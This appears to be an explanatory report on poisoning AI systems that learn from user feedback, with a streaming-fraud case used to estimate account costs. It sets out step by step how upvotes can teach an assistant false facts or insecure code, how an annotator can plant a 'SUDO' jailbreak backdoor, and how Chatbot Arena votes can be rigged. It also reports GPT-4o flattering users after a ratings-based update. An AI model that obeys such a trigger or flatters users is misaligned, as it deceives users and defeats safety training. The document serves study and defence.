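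The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) cites an October 2017 email in which Smith counted 1,040 accounts. Each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of about 661,000 plays and an estimated $3,307 in royalties a day. The indictment alleges that he later had as many as 10,000 active accounts across several streaming services. Registering the accounts took so much work that he paid people in the United States and abroad to do it.

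According to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* (2026), prosecutors counted 80.9 million fraudulent plays from family plans on YouTube Music in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million plays for Taylor Swift's catalogue. At the 2017 rate of 636 plays per account per day, the fraudulent plays would take about 4,200 accounts on that one service.

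Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) reports that on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to repay almost $8.1 million. The indictment had alleged more than $10 million in royalties.

Ten thousand accounts would be 1% of a service with a million users but only 0.01% of one with 100 million. They would be enough for every experiment in the table except the largest tests of gradient ascent. An operation of this size could therefore supply enough accounts to attack a small service or a narrow category on a large one, but it could not supply 1% of a major platform's users.

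According to the indictment, Smith moved $1.3 million between about 2020 and 2023 to the cards that paid for the accounts. If this covered 10,000 accounts, each cost about $130 over the period. At that price, a million accounts would cost $130 million. The 302 accounts on MovieLens-1M would cost about $39,000, or nearly $800 for each additional person who saw the target. Smith needed paid subscriptions, and free accounts would presumably be much cheaper.

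His accounts also earned money directly, about $3 a day each at 636 plays a day and half a cent per play. A promotion attack earns nothing until genuine users see the target and buy it, so the attacker can afford much less per account unless the product is valuable.

The two schemes would also look different to a fraud detector. Smith spread his plays over hundreds of thousands of songs because, as he wrote in 2019, a song with too many plays "comes down". Someone promoting a single item can't do this, since every fake user normally has to interact with the target. But an account that rates 31 items is far less conspicuous than one that plays music all day. A distributor warned Smith about suspected fraud in 2018, and a streaming service concluded in 2019 that he had committed it, but prosecutors say the scheme continued until 2024.

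## Poisoning other AI systems that learn from user feedback

Chat assistants and public rankings of AI models also use feedback from people the operator doesn't know. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models using visitors' votes.

### How ratings change an assistant

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide it into four stages:

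1. Fine-tune a language model on example conversations.
2. Show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer.
3. Train a reward model, which learns to give the preferred response a higher score.
4. Train the assistant by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The scores commonly follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer A to B is

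$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, people prefer A 73% of the time.

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant itself on pairs of responses. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and minimizes the average of

$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[r-z_0]\big),\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

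Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r compares how likely the model is to answer prompt x with response y before and after training. z₀ measures how far the assistant's responses overall have moved from the original model's, and β is a constant. A thumbs-up therefore makes the response more likely, and a thumbs-down makes it less likely.

An update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, suggests that such ratings can noticeably change how a deployed assistant behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from being too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Automated evaluations and a small user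 trial had looked good, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt something was off. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April 2025, three days after completing the release.

This was not an attack, and OpenAI had changed several things at once. The episode therefore doesn't show how much the ratings contributed or how many false ones an attacker would need.

### Fake votes instead of fake clicks

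The parts of a recommender attack have rough equivalents in the other two systems:

| Recommender | Chat assistant | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Fake user | Dishonest user or annotator | Dishonest voter |
| Click or rating | Rating of a response, or choice between two | Choice between two models' responses |
| Target item | Claim or behaviour to promote | Model to promote |
| Filler items | Prompt that produces the response | Votes on other models |
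| Retraining | Next round of preference training | Recalculation of the scores |

Poisoning an assistant through user feedback differs from poisoning a recommender in several ways. A company training an assistant can vet the annotators it hires and filter the public's ratings before training on them. Someone rating an assistant can reward only text the assistant has produced, whereas a fake user of a recommender can click any item in the catalogue. A fake profile mainly affects recommendations for people with similar tastes, but a false claim that an assistant has learned can appear in anyone's conversation.

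### Teaching false facts with upvotes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, study an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the responses. The attacker gets the assistant to produce a false claim by including it in the prompt. To make the assistant believe in an invented animal called a wag, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Ask the assistant to flip a coin and reply that the wag lives in the African jungle if it lands on heads, or that no such species exists if it lands on tails.
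2. Add the question "What is a Wag?" to the same prompt.
3. Upvote the false reply and downvote the true one.
4. Repeat this until the operator next trains on user ratings.

The coin flip gives the rating more influence. As with the loss in the unrolled attack on recommenders, the slope shrinks as the reply's probability grows, from 0.5 at 50% to 0.01 at 99%. If the false reply were very unlikely, the attacker would seldom get a chance to upvote it. In 150 attempts, GPT-5 gave the false reply about 43% of the time.

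Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings and used them to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The training set had 2,000 rated responses, of which 200 came from the attacker. With KTO, the model gave the attacker's answer at these rates, in percent:

| False content | Two-option questions, before | Two-option questions, after | Open-ended questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
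| Invented animals | 5 | 51 (65 with step 2) | No clear effect |
| Financial news | 34 | 81 | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53 | 60 |

Guessing on a two-option question gives 50%, so the results of 51% and 53% don't show that the model learned the false answer. It may only have lost its preference for the correct one. The open-ended questions are a better test, and the false facts had no clear effect on those answers even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, the model gave false answers 16% of the time.

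The attack worked better on code, where it made the model turn off the check that a program is talking to the right server. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model can already do than to teach it a new fact. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who relied on such tests could miss the attack.

The number of poisoned ratings seemed to matter more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This resembles the factorization model that fits only existing ratings, where users who haven't rated the target don't counteract the fake users. The ordinary examples came from a general dataset, so few could have been about the same headlines. On a popular topic, genuine users' ratings might offset the attacker's.

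The attack was weaker when the model was trained with DPO. The model gave the false answer about the invented animals in about 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but both figures are far below the 51% and 65% in the table.

### Annotators who plant a backdoor

The 2023 attack by Rando and Tramèr assumes a malicious annotator who writes prompts and compares the responses. The annotator adds a secret word, such as "SUDO", to harmful requests and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The aim is to train an assistant that obeys any harmful request containing the word and otherwise behaves safely.

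They simulated this by altering a public set of about 42,500 comparisons collected by Anthropic. Poisoning 0.5% of them, or 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model. The model's accuracy at recognizing the safer response fell from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. But the backdoor reached the finished assistant only when the attacker mislabelled about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100.

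The difference probably arises because the reward model learns directly from the false labels, while the assistant has to produce harmful text during reinforcement learning before it can be rewarded for it. Less poisoning was enough when training was longer or the attack was limited to a single topic. The 5% figure assumes that the operator reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning.

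Choosing the poisoned examples carefully made little difference. Rando and Tramèr let one attacker poison the conversations with the most harmful responses, and the reward model was corrupted about as badly as when the conversations were chosen at random. But in recommenders, the choice of filler items can determine whether an attack works.

Later experiments also found that a model can learn a false preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs rewarded unrequested negative opinions about AI. After DPO, Pythia and Qwen both preferred the attacker's response in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded in only 30% of cases for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. When an attack does work, more training may not remove it. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that an attack on a small vision-language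 model, using 8% poisoned data, remained effective through five passes of DPO training.

### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to calculate a Bradley-Terry score for each model. The resulting ranking is much like a recommender that shows everyone the same list. The votes may also affect the models themselves, since LMArena, as the site was later called, says its users' preferences have changed how companies train them.

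To promote a particular model, an attacker has to recognize it before voting. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers on the words that models use in their responses. With well-chosen prompts, these identified most target models with over 95% accuracy, and building them cost about $440. The researchers then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million genuine votes. An "interaction" is any prompt the attacker submits, including those for which the target doesn't appear and the attacker doesn't vote:

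| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

They say that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That holds for six of the eight one-place moves among the top five, but pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125. The number of interactions measures effort better than the number of votes, because any given model appears in only about 1.5% of comparisons.

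Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) reduce this waste in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* by voting on every pair. For example, if the target scores 1.00 and the rival just ahead of it scores 1.01, a vote for a third model over the rival lowers the rival's score and may let the target overtake it.

Min and colleagues' strongest method recalculates the scores for each possible vote and picks the one that most improves the target's position relative to the model ahead. The attacker can solve this small bilevel problem one vote at a time because there are only four options and refitting the scores is quick. With 20,000 interactions, the target rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs containing it. They also say that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but their main comparisons use 20,000.

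Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (*Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026) tested similar attacks on a set of about 100,000 votes. Adding fewer than 2,000 votes could move many models by two or three places, and adding up to 10,000 could move some by as many as 20. The number required grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. If that holds for Arena's main text ranking, which has over five million votes, a rise of two or three places could take up to 100,000 votes. The attacker's share of the votes matters here, unlike in the test with false financial news, because genuine votes directly counteract fake ones.

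An attacker can also influence the ranking without casting a dishonest vote. In the simulation, entering prompts in Hungarian and voting for the better response moved a model called Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place, because it did comparatively well in that language. A company could submit copies of a model that usually loses to the company's own model but does well against rival models. This raised one model by 15 places.

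### Defences on the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes when a response revealed the model's name. After Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, the site began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. Arena also excludes votes from its side-by-side mode, where users choose the models by name.

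Such measures mainly make an attack more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that rejecting repeated prompts would cost the attacker about $2.20 per prompt, because each new prompt needs its own classifier. The 206,000 interactions needed to move a model from fifth to first place would then cost about $450,000 instead of $440. The estimate doesn't hold if the attacker can recognize the target model without a new classifier, for example by a watermark its owner has hidden in its text.

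As in recommenders, attackers are difficult to detect when they imitate genuine users. A statistical test caught attackers who voted at random on pairs without the target, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed those attackers, but also misled honest readers. Min and colleagues found that their attacker could evade a similar test by making about 20% of its votes normal, which reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%. Discarding votes that contradicted earlier results still left the target six or seven places higher.

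Fleisig and colleagues changed the leaderboard to give more weight to wins by strong models. The largest gain from submitting copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

All three studies used simulations to avoid corrupting the live ranking. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate it.

### Which lessons carry over

The research on recommenders applies most directly to leaderboards. In both, the attacker submits false preferences, genuine data counteracts them, and items just below a threshold are easiest to move. Fleisig and colleagues found that models gained the most places when they ranked below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores. Similarly, the list-based attack on matrix factorization favoured users whose recommendation lists the target item had almost made. Limits on accounts help in both cases.

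For chat assistants, the experiments show only that false ratings can change a small open model when the operator trains on them without filtering. The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method and the kind of question. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards of commercial services. People outside these companies don't know what share of user ratings reaches training, so they can't calculate how many accounts an attacker would need to supply 200 or even 5,000 poisoned examples.

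It is also unclear whether optimization would help. The coin-flip prompt is a fixed rule, like the heuristic attacks on recommenders. Rando and Tramèr's attacker gained no clear advantage by choosing the most harmful examples. An attacker could instead train a surrogate assistant and search for the prompts and ratings that change it most. Each trial would require fine-tuning a language model, which took less than an hour on one processor in Hillel and colleagues' set-up. The search would be worthwhile only if its results transferred to the commercial assistant, which the experiments described here don't test.
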